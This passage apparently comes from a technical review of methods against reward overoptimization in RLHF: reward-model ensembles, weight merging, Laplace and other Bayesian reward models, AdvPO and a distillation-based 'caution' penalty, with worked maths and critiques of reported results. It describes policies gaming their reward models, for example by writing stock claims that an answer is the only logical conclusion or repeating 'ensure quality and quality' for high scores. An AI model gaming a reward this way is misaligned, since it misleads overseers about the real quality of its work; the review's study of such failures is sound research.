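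The source of the labels probably matters most. In the earlier experiment, a gold reward model both labeled the comparisons and judged the policies, so its preferences counted as the truth. If it overrated long answers, a policy that wrote long answers would have scored well. The Google reward models learned from people's choices, which can mislead a reward model in consistent ways. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note that raters often rely on simple criteria such as length, bullet points and politeness instead of subtler ones.

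Coste and colleagues added errors by randomly flipping a quarter of their labels, but random flips don't favor any particular kind of response. They give each reward model different noise to fit, depending on its seed, and an ensemble is good at detecting such differences. A consistent human bias, however, affects every member in the same direction.

The two teams also measured different things. A gold score can reveal an error only if the gold model scores responses with that error lower. The Google team used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the comparisons, and counted lists and numbers, which required no reward model. It could therefore find errors that a gold score might miss.

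The amount of optimization also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at several KL weights, usually for 20,000 steps, while the main runs of Coste and colleagues lasted 3,000. The steps are not directly comparable, and an extended run of 10,000 steps by Coste and colleagues remained stable. In best-of-n, Coste and colleagues optimized harder, using up to 12,500 samples, compared with 64 for Eisenstein and colleagues. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

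### Cheaper ensembles

Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. Several teams have tried to get the benefits of a varied ensemble from a single pretrained network.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so five corrections take far less memory than five networks. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the team trained only 1.25% as many parameters as the full network has.

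Five LoRA corrections tend to end up similar, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favors variety. To compute it, they stack one matrix from each correction and take the nuclear norm of the stack, which is the sum of its singular values. For matrices of the same overall magnitude, this sum is larger when the rows point in more independent directions.

The added term raised the 7-billion-parameter ensemble's accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0% but did not change a smaller ensemble's accuracy. It also made the ensemble's disagreement more informative, because disagreement now rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. Without the term, disagreement rose so fast early in training that it barely distinguished good policies from overoptimized ones.

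A policy trained on the mean of the varied ensemble still overoptimized, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean eliminated the decline in gold score in the summary task. However, a gold model had relabeled all the comparisons in that task, so the experiment had the same limitation as Coste and colleagues' experiment. Models with varied weights can also still make similar judgments, since two different corrections can both reward length.

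Ahmed and colleagues used even less compute by giving one shared network three output layers, and their model matched a full ensemble on gold reward. They expected different starting weights in the output layers to create enough variety. But all three layers take the same features as input, so none can separate two responses that those features don't distinguish.

Ramé and colleagues went further and merged the ensemble into one model, which takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. Their method, WARM, fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates and other settings, and then averages their weights. Averaging works because networks that start from the same pretraining usually stay close enough for their averaged weights to function. WARM therefore can't use the varied pretraining that helped most in the Google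 study.

In the study's summary task, a policy trained on the average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same language model that had labeled the training comparisons. A separate control reward still collapsed eventually, and averaging ten models delayed the collapse without raising the control reward's peak.

Merging also loses the disagreement signal, because one set of weights produces one score. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this, and their analysis suggests that merging preserves shared errors. In a simplified model, each training run learns to use a certain feature with probability p. Averaging the models' scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². The weight of a feature that one run in ten learns therefore drops from 0.1 to 0.01, but a feature that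 every run learns, such as response length, keeps its full weight of 1 under both methods. Ramé and colleagues expect WARM to reproduce a length bias that all its members had.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes a merged reward model first released in December 2025. Fu and Xue copy some layers of one network into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token (the small unit of text that a language model processes). After training, they merge the experts into a network of the original size, with 75% of the weight on the always-active expert.

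Fu and Xue point out that ensembles and WARM remain vulnerable when reward models share biases. But their own experts start as identical copies and learn from the same comparisons. Their policies' gold scores still declined after peaking but ended well above those of policies trained on an ordinary reward model. In a comparison judged by a language model, their best version beat a policy trained on the mean of four reward models 22.0% of the time, lost 17.6% and tied otherwise. The gold model had also learned from the same human comparisons, so it could have had the same biases.

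None of these four teams tested its method on an error that all the ensemble members were known to share. Their results support the claim that these methods can provide most of an ordinary ensemble's benefit with far fewer computing resources. They don't show that any of the methods would have prevented the lists or the missing numbers.

### Reward models from different families

A developer can also combine reward models from different organizations, with different designs and training data. *HARVE* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to help. It tested eight open reward models from five families on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit a reward model. On average, each model preferred the good response between 68% and 84% of the time, but all had weak spots, which sometimes differed between models. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in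 most categories, so size alone did not fix these weak spots.

Some of the models' weaknesses did overlap. When the altered response had its hedges removed, one model preferred the good response only 21% of the time and a model from another family only 40%, so averaging the two would not have helped.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against such a mixture to solve grade-school math problems. Language models estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the policy's reward was the logarithm of that probability. The researchers left the true answers out of the reward and used them to measure the policy's real accuracy.

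When the policy's own network was the only evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write stock phrases saying that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the scores of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy found templates of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted, even though the four came from different developers. Because the researchers used the mean, we can't tell from this experiment whether taking the minimum would have delayed the collapse.

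A little outside evidence worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that detecting a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble. A developer can look up the answers to math problems, but for most requests to an assistant, the outside evidence would have to come from people.

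## Bayesian reward models for language models, and how good their uncertainty is

Five reward models can agree on something that their training comparisons don't determine. A posterior is meant to distinguish what the comparisons determine from what they leave open. Bayesian REX used sampling to compute a posterior for video games, but language model researchers have mostly used faster approximations. A common one takes a single trained reward model and estimates how far its weights could move before it fit the comparisons noticeably worse.

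### The Laplace approximation

The posterior probability of a set of weights w is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the choices people made. Let L(w) be the logarithm of that product. The Laplace approximation then takes four steps:

1. Find the weights ŵ that make L as large as possible. With a normal prior centered on zero, this is ordinary reward model training plus a cost on large weights.
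2. Measure how sharply L curves downward at ŵ. The result is a matrix H, the negative of L's second derivatives. High curvature in some direction means that moving the weights that way soon makes people's choices improbable, so the data determine the weights well in that direction.
3. Replace L with a parabola that has the same peak and the same curvature. The exponential of a downward parabola has the shape of a normal distribution, so the approximate posterior is normal, with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹.
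4. Read off a variance for each response. If the score is w·z, where z lists the response's features, the variance is zᵀH⁻¹z.

For a linear output layer trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, the curvature is

H = Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the comparisons. For each one, d is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the fitted probability of the choice people made. The prior variance of each weight is 1/λ, and I is the identity matrix.

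Suppose a reward model has two features, clarity and flattery. People have judged 100 pairs in which one response was a unit clearer and both were equally flattering. If λ is 1 and we leave out the factor p(1 − p) for now, H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

H = diag(101, 1), so H⁻¹ = diag(1/101, 1)

The reward for one unit of clarity then has a standard deviation of √(1/101), or about 0.1, and the reward for one unit of flattery has a standard deviation of 1. The comparisons cut the uncertainty about clarity tenfold but left the uncertainty about flattery unchanged from the prior, just as Alice's robot learned nothing about lava from her maps. Ten units of flattery add nothing to a response's expected reward, because the best estimate of the flattery weight is zero, but they lower its score by 10 points if the developer subtracts one standard deviation.

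If an ensemble of linear layers were trained on these 100 pairs without a penalty on large weights, each member's flattery weight would stay at its random starting value. The members' disagreement about flattery would then depend only on how widely those values were scattered. The corresponding assumption in the Laplace approximation is explicit in the prior, but someone still has to choose it. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation for flattery would be 10 instead of 1, while the one for clarity would still be about 0.1.

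The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the model predicts an even split among raters, and it shrinks as the choice becomes more predictable. Including it lowers the first entry of H from 101 to at most 26, which raises the standard deviation for clarity to about 0.2 or more. If the model gave each choice a 90% probability, the entry would be 10 and the standard deviation about 0.32. Some implementations drop the factor to save computation, which makes their reward models' standard deviation for clarity about half what it should be, or less.

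The approximation describes only the peak at ŵ. A very different set of weights might explain the comparisons equally well, but we can't detect that from the curvature at ŵ.

### Laplace-LoRA reward models

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the method to more than the output layer. They fine-tuned a reward model with LoRA and then computed a posterior over the weights of the LoRA correction. The score is not a linear function of these weights, so they treated it as approximately linear near ŵ:

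r(w) ≈ r(ŵ) + g · (w − ŵ)

where g is the gradient, which records how much the response's score would change if each weight moved slightly. The gradient takes the place of the feature list z, and the variance becomes gᵀH⁻¹g. A response gets a high variance if its score is sensitive to changes in the weights that the comparisons barely constrain. The calculation happens after ordinary training, so the developer needs only one reward model.

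The experiment reused parts of the 2023 ensemble study led by Thomas Coste, who was also a co-author of this one. It kept the same policy size (1.4 billion parameters), 7-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n test, with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The proxy had 70 million parameters. The team subtracted either k standard deviations or k times the variance from each of the proxy's scores.

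With the ordinary proxy, the gold score rose and then declined as n grew. Both penalties reduced this decline. The penalty on the selected responses also grew with n, which suggests that heavy selection favors responses with high posterior uncertainty. The two penalties performed similarly at moderate strengths, though the variance penalty may have been slightly better. At strengths of 10 to 30, the standard deviation penalty hurt the gold score more. One likely reason is that it penalizes small uncertainties more heavily. With k = 30, a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers a response's score by 3 points under the standard deviation penalty but only 0.3 under the variance penalty.

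An ensemble without any Laplace penalty clearly beat the single ordinary reward model, and adding the penalty to the ensemble improved it further. To combine the two, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores of the n reward models and assumed that their errors were independent, so the variance of the average was

(Λ₁ + … + Λₙ) / n²

where Λᵢ is the Laplace variance from model i. This formula ignores the models' disagreement. Suppose five models score a response 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and −1.0, each with a Laplace variance of 1. The formula gives 0.2, exactly as it would if all five scores were the same. Treating the five posteriors as equally likely alternatives would instead add the variance of the scores, 1.40, to the average Laplace variance, for a total of 2.40. The combined method therefore benefits from averaging and from each model's own uncertainty, but it discards the signal that Coste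 and colleagues had relied on.

All the results for the Bayesian reward model come from best-of-n. The paper's conclusion states that the method also achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the paper reports no such experiment. In its example of reinforcement learning with an ordinary proxy, the trained policy was asked for a company that gives back to the community and wrote "ensure quality and quality" over and over, which received a proxy score of 7.1 and a gold score of −0.9. Best-of-n with 12,500 samples moves the output at most about 8.4 nats from the starting policy and can only choose among responses that policy would write. Reinforcement learning can shift a policy towards text that the starting model would almost never produce, so an uncertainty penalty that works for best-of-n may not be enough there.

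### Rewards built from non-negative factors

Two designs from February 2026 build uncertainty into the reward model during training. Both use variational inference, which starts with a simple family of distributions and trains its parameters so that the distribution fits the data while staying close to the prior.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, designed a reward model to rely less on superficial cues such as length. Their network represents each response by 1,024 factors θ, and the reward is the sum of the products θₖΦₖ, where the weights Φ are the same for every response. All factors and weights must be zero or positive, and the priors favor values near zero, so only a few factors should matter for any response. Both θ and Φ have probability distributions. The spread in θ is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty,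 and the spread in Φ epistemic uncertainty.

The global list can correct errors in the factors. In 25.5% of the test pairs, the factors alone ranked the worse response higher, and weighting them by Φ reversed the ranking. In another 64.9%, the factors alone already ranked the better response higher, and the weighting increased the margin.

With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter network, the model's accuracy on held-out preferences was 74.2%, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble of three. On RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, the model scored 72.5%, the ordinary reward model 64.5% and the ensemble 65.2%. The advantage was larger when data were scarce or when many labels had been flipped. For an 8-billion-parameter network, the design added only 1.3% to training time.

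Duan and colleagues also ran a best-of-n test with up to 405 samples for each of 1,000 prompts. With the newer of their two base models, selecting responses with the ordinary reward model led to overoptimization as n grew, while the gold score of the Bayesian model's choices held up.

The evidence on length is mixed. In the hard subset of another benchmark, RM-Bench, the worse response is longer and better formatted. On this subset, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123, but the model still chose the better response only 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the ordinary reward model. Guessing would have scored 50%, so something closely tied to length or formatting still misled the model in most cases.

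The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller than the paper reports. The team trained two 8-billion-parameter policies against the new reward model and tested them on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The paper gives average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the averages it lists for the starting models don't match their individual benchmark scores. Recalculated from those scores, the first policy's average rose from 67.5% to 75.0% and the second's from 62.1% to 62.3%. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of the first gain. On one of them, a trivia test, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, probably more because the policy presented its answers differently than because it learned new facts. For the second policy, four of the five other reward models produced a higher average. These benchmarks also can't show whether the learned reward kept rising while quality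 fell.

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the Bayesian part. The objective multiplies the penalty for departing from the prior by 0.00001, where exact variational inference would use a multiplier of 1 for each response's factors, so the fitted spreads are far from a true posterior. With a multiplier of 0.000001, RewardBench accuracy was still 72.7%. The team also trained its model with a learning rate five times that of the baselines. The non-negative structure and the training settings may therefore explain much of the gain. The policies received a single score, as in ordinary RLHF, with no penalty based on uncertainty.

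Because no part of the reward can be negative, the model can withhold reward for a bad trait but can't subtract it. One of the more highly valued factors responds to refusals. It activated most strongly when the answer to a question about how to blow up a balloon was "Sorry, but I can't assist with that". The factor adds a little reward to useless refusals as well as justified ones.

### Updating from examples in the prompt

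The other design lets people change the reward without retraining the network. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) placed several example comparisons in the reward model's prompt, followed by the response to be scored. The network infers from the examples what kind of response people want and returns a utility u and a confidence s for each response.

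For a pair of responses, these numbers define a Beta distribution over the probability that people prefer the first one. Its mean μ is sigmoid(u − u′), the usual Bradley-Terry probability. Its concentration τ grows with the two confidence scores, and its standard deviation is

√(μ(1 − μ) / (τ + 1))

This can distinguish the regular guest from the stranger, who each had a 60% chance of choosing coffee. With τ = 100, the standard deviation around 60% is about 5 percentage points, as for the regular guest, whose habits the host knows well. With τ = 2, it is about 28 percentage points, as for the stranger.

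The training objective, however, does not tie τ to how familiar a response is. It combines a term for fitting people's choices with a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, and multiplies the penalty by λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt. If people prefer the first response with probability q, the ideal Beta distribution has

μ = (1 + qN/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

τ = 2 + N/λ

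Hong and colleagues prove this for q = 1, and the same calculation works for every other value of q. The ideal μ depends on people's preferences, but the ideal τ depends only on λ and N. With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the ideal τ is 82 for every pair. A perfectly trained confidence score would therefore indicate how many examples the prompt contained, but not whether they settled the question. A real network may return a lower τ for a strange response, but its training doesn't ensure this.

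Giving the model more examples raised its accuracy on RM-Bench, from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 70.2% without any examples, so on general preferences the new design was only about as accurate, even with 64 examples. It had a clearer advantage when the desired preferences changed. After seeing examples in which people preferred harmful or dishonest responses, it followed the reversed preference in up to 89% of cases, which a fixed reward model can't do.

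The model also tracked mixed evidence. The team reversed between 0% and 100% of the examples and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new moral dilemmas. Ideally, the two percentages would match. The average gap was 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64. Both gaps were smaller than those of a language model asked to judge the pairs directly. In a separate test with 32 safety examples, the gap was 25 points without the penalty towards the uniform distribution and 10 points with it. The Bayesian part helped here, though by improving the predicted preference μ.

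For reinforcement learning, the team gave the reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect math solutions and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The reward was the utility multiplied by a positive function of the confidence. The policy's accuracy on a math test rose from 37.2% to 53.8%. Training on an ordinary reward model gave 51.4%, and training on an exact check of the answers gave 50.4%. Setting λ to 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered the result to 50.2%, so the choice of λ mattered as much as the choice of method. Multiplying by confidence moves uncertain scores towards an arbitrary zero, whether they are positive or negative, whereas an uncertainty penalty always lowers them.

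This design comes closer to Russell's third principle than a fixed reward model does, because human judgments can keep changing the reward after training. But the developer chooses the examples, and the reward model has no way to request one. It will also learn a harmful preference as readily as a good one if the examples express it.

### Testing the uncertainty itself

Most studies judge an uncertainty estimate by whether the final policy improves, which mixes the quality of the estimate with the effects of averaging, penalties and training settings. *RewardUQ* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, instead compared several methods by how well their uncertainty separated correct judgments from errors. The methods were:

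- **Head ensemble.** Twenty small output networks share one frozen language model.
- **LoRA ensemble.** Eight LoRA corrections, each with its own output layer, modify the same pretrained network.
- **Dropout.** The team trained a policy with direct preference optimization and computed its implied reward 20 times, each time with different parts of the final layer's input switched off.
- **Bayesian linear head.** A Laplace approximation covers one linear output layer on a frozen language model.

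Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A judgment counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs with a confident and correct judgment, and the confident-false rate is the share with a confident but wrong one.

Suppose three reward models each judge 1,000 pairs and get 800 right. The first is confident more often when it is right than when it is wrong, the second is always confident, and the third is equally likely to be confident whether it is right or wrong. The last two columns show what would happen if a developer sent every low-confidence judgment to a person.

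| Reward model | Confident-true | Confident-false | Ranking score | Pairs sent to a person | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative uncertainty | 50% | 4% | 0.48 | 460 | 160 of 200 |
| Always confident | 80% | 20% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 of 200 |
| Uninformative uncertainty | 50% | 12.5% | 0.25 | 375 | 75 of 200 |

The ranking score is the one *RewardUQ* uses to compare methods. With a for accuracy, it is

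(confident-true rate) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (confident-false rate) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

It rewards confidence when the model is right and penalizes it when the model is wrong. The 0.2 sets how much accuracy itself counts. In the table, people would find an error in about 35% of the pairs that the first model sent them and 20% of those from the third, the same rate as if the developer had chosen pairs at random.

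The team also measured calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Expected calibration error groups pairs by their predicted probability. If a reward model gives a probability of 80% to one group and people make the predicted choice in 70% of those pairs, the group's error is 0.1. The measure averages these errors, weighted by group size. Expected bound calibration error does the same for the upper and lower limits that the intervals imply, but counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside a limit. If the lower limit averages 60% and the observed frequency is 55%, the error is 0.05. A model that always gave limits of 0% and 100% would have no bound error, so this measure has to be read together with the confident rates.

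Checking whether two responses' reward intervals overlap can miss a confident comparison. In the clarity and flattery example, take two responses with one unit of flattery each, one of them a unit clearer, and suppose the fitted weight on clarity is 1. They score 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of about 1 because of the uncertainty about flattery. Their one-standard-deviation intervals overlap, running from about 0 to 2 and from −1 to 1. But the flattery terms cancel when we subtract one score from the other, so the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The test would label this judgment unconfident even though, under the posterior, the clearer response almost certainly has the higher reward.

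### What the comparison found

The team trained the methods on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The starting models were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork, an AI developer, had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The team ran the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation they require.

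The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on one of the datasets. The choice of β, the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean, may also have affected the order. It was two for the head ensemble and dropout but only half for the Bayesian head. Half a standard deviation on either side covers just 38% of a normal distribution, so the Bayesian head's intervals do not show the full range of values that are plausible under the posterior. Narrower intervals overlap less often and so produce more confident judgments, both true and false.

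The choice of starting model affected the results more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble leave the language model frozen, and both did much better on the Skywork models than on the general ones. On the general models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the network itself. As with Bayesian REX, a last-layer posterior is limited by the features it uses. Most earlier studies started from general pretrained models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that many of them would have done better with a model already trained to judge responses.

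Larger models brought diminishing returns. Their accuracy generally improved or leveled off, and their confident-true rate rose, but their confident-false rate fell more slowly. The team attributes this to greater overconfidence in larger models. The calibration results complicate that explanation, because the smaller models kept most predictions near 50% but were slightly overconfident in the rest. Larger models may simply make confident predictions more often, and so make more of their mistakes with confidence.

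The methods differed little in calibration. Expected calibration error mostly stayed below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, though the head ensemble's bound error rose sharply on the general 32-billion-parameter model. Methods with similar calibration could differ in ranking score, so good average calibration doesn't guarantee that a reward model will flag the responses it scores wrongly.

The team did not use any of the methods to train a policy or select its outputs, because they wanted to study the uncertainty apart from the complications of training. The results therefore don't show whether a better ranking score would mean less overoptimization. RewardBench pairs are fixed in advance, while optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates. If one response in a hundred were confidently overrated, a random response would rarely be a problem, but the candidates in a best-of-100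 selection would have a 63% chance of including at least one overrated response. Coste and colleagues had already found that loss on held-out comparisons didn't predict which reward models a policy would exploit, and a confident-false rate measured on fixed pairs could also fail to predict this.

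## Penalizing responses unlike the training data: AdvPO and caution

Because ensembles miss errors that all their members share, Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that explicitly represent how far responses are from the preference data. The reward for a summary much longer than any that raters saw would then count as uncertain, even if every reward model scored the summary highly.

AdvPO and caution both follow this idea with only one reward model each. AdvPO compares responses with those in the reward model's training data and uses the result to train a policy. Caution compares them with the policy's ordinary responses to help choose a response in best-of-n selection.

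### How AdvPO measures unfamiliarity

AdvPO, short for Adversarial Policy Optimization, comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Like the Bayesian linear head, it works with the reward model's output layer, where the reward is φ̂·e. Here φ̂ is the list of learned weights and e is the embedding, the list of features that the network computes for a prompt and response. AdvPO collects the training embeddings in a matrix

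M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

The sum runs over every response in the comparisons, preferred or rejected, and λ is a constant that keeps M invertible. The uncertainty of a new response is

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where b sets the overall level of caution. As with that head's variance, U is small in directions that the data cover and large elsewhere. The developer computes M⁻¹ once, so each new response takes little extra work.

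But the Bayesian head sums over the differences between paired responses, while AdvPO sums over the responses themselves. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, one response in each pair was a unit clearer and both were equally flattering. Suppose the clarity values were 1 and 0, all 200 responses contained one unit of flattery, and λ = 1. AdvPO's uncertainty about a unit of flattery is then only about 0.1b, although no rater chose between more and less flattery. The Bayesian head kept a standard deviation of 1. AdvPO therefore measures whether a response resembles the training responses, not whether the comparisons determine its reward.

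Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the reward's error is very likely to be at most U plus a constant. The constant covers errors in the embeddings. The method drops it because it is the same for every response, although the errors themselves may differ between responses. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly object that such methods account for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty in the representations learned in pretraining.

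### Training against the worst plausible reward

AdvPO treats as plausible all weights φ for which

(φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

This confidence region is an ellipsoid around φ̂, narrower in directions that the training data covers well. AdvPO trains the policy to maximize its average reward under the worst weights in the region. Because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, AdvPO measures how much the policy's average reward exceeds that of a set of reference responses, such as those that raters preferred.

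Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the references. Under weights φ, the policy's lead is φ·g. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the smallest lead in the region is

φ̂·g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

and the policy maximizes this minus the usual KL penalty.

A per-sample penalty would instead compute each response's uncertainty separately and subtract the average. Suppose half the policy's responses differ from the references by +1 in an unfamiliar direction and the other half by −1, and that b and M are both 1 in that direction. The per-sample penalty is 1, while AdvPO's is zero because the two halves cancel. If every response differed by +1, both penalties would be 1. AdvPO's zero penalty in the first case makes sense if the reward's error is linear in the embedding, since an error that overrates one half then underrates the other equally.

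Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty is never larger than the per-sample one, so AdvPO is less pessimistic. That doesn't guarantee a better policy. In Lavaland, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for a whole path.

### AdvPO's results

The team first ran a gold-and-proxy experiment with models based on Meta's LLaMA. The policies and proxies had 7 billion parameters, and the gold models had 13 billion. To provoke overoptimization, the team flipped 30% of the labels and removed the KL penalty. With ordinary PPO, the gold score rose and then fell over 1,500 steps. With AdvPO, the gold score stayed high and the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

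The fuller conference version, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, reports the correlation between uncertainty and the gap between proxy and gold scores. For AdvPO's measure, it was 0.98 in dialogue and 0.99 in summaries. An ensemble of three reward models of the same size reached 0.98 and 0.91, while an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models reached only 0.79 and −0.59. These correlations appear to describe averages over many responses, and both quantities grow during training. They suggest that the measure can be used to detect when a policy has over-optimized the proxy reward, but not that it can be used to identify the bad response in a batch.

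Ensemble disagreement is a poor guide to the quality of individual responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found a correlation of −0.05 between the disagreement of two reward models and the gold score of individual responses from the starting model. Disagreement was informative only when it was high.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human comparisons and tested the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compared each pair of responses in both orders. If it rated them equal or its two answers conflicted, three people voted. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, and the rest were ties.

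| Opponent | Dialogue, win–loss | Summaries, win–loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0%–20.0% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25.0% | 55%–39% |
| AdvPO's uncertainty as a per-sample penalty | 36.0%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| Three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43.0%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
| The same three, with reference responses | 38.0%–21.5% | 76%–19% |
| Three 7-billion-parameter reward models | 29.3%–21.9% | 60%–33% |
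| Five LoRA reward models | 65.5%–19.0% | 84%–16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but on summaries much of its advantage came from the reference responses. It beat AdvPO without references by about as much as it beat ordinary PPO, and its lead shrank to 55%–39% when PPO also used references. If those two policies were equally good, a gap that large would still appear by chance in about one in ten tests of 100 posts.

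The comparison with the per-sample penalty has the same complication, because the policy trained with that penalty apparently didn't use references. The team added references to a per-sample penalty only for the small ensemble, whose reward models were weaker. We therefore can't tell how much of AdvPO's advantage comes from using one worst case for the whole policy.

### Random network distillation

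Caution adapts a method from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which used it for the opposite purpose, to make an agent seek out unfamiliar situations. One network, the target, starts with random weights and never changes. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output in the situations the agent has visited. The predictor tends to match the target only in situations like those it was trained on, so a large error marks a situation as new. The agent receives the error as a bonus.

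In a test on images, the error for one class fell as the predictor trained on more images of that class. The paper also considers the objection that a good enough optimizer might find a predictor that matches the target everywhere, which would remove the signal.

In theory, this method may detect no more than an ensemble does. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, half the mean squared error of a predictor with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of K + 1 separately trained networks of the same design. One predictor with 200 outputs could then replace the 201 reward models needed to estimate a variance to within about 10%, but it would miss anything that disagreement among those models failed to detect.

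Their formula also shows that the ensemble's variance in this limit depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. Disagreement among its members is therefore already a kind of distance from the data. The result is only a rough guide to real reward models, which are finite and start from pretrained weights.

### Caution: turning the bonus into a penalty

An exploring agent can learn from an unfamiliar situation once it gets there, but best-of-n selection doesn't reveal the true quality of the response it picks, so nothing corrects a bad choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) therefore subtracts the prediction error from the reward.

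Their target is not random. It is the reward model's own internal representation T(y) after its first ten layers. A separate predictor P learns to reproduce this representation on responses that the policy wrote to training problems, which nobody has to label. The selected response is the one with the highest

r(y) − λ · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

Computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward.

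The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and the main reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. They checked the selected answers against the correct ones, so the results don't depend on a gold model. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

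| Test | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is the relative improvement of caution's best accuracy at any n over the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. When both are measured at n = 512, caution's accuracy is 9.6 percentage points higher.

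On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. Formatting may partly explain this. The GSM8K prompt required the policy to end with its answer in a set format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out responses that don't. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. A format check might have produced some of the gain, but the paper doesn't compare caution with one.

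The choice of target strongly affected accuracy. With a random target, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with up to 81.0% for caution in the same test. The 2018 objection was also relevant. Predictors with the target's full architecture had about half the error of simpler ones, but their final accuracy was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%.

### What the theorem assumes

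Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting where responses are points drawn from a normal distribution and the true and learned rewards are both linear. The true reward depends only on certain familiar directions. The learned reward is correct in those directions but also depends on unfamiliar ones. The predictor trains only on points in the familiar directions, so its error approximates how far a response extends outside them.

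As n grows, the best true reward among the samples grows roughly as √(2 log n). Caution falls short of this by at most a fixed amount, so the relative shortfall goes to zero. Ordinary best-of-n achieves only a fraction

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

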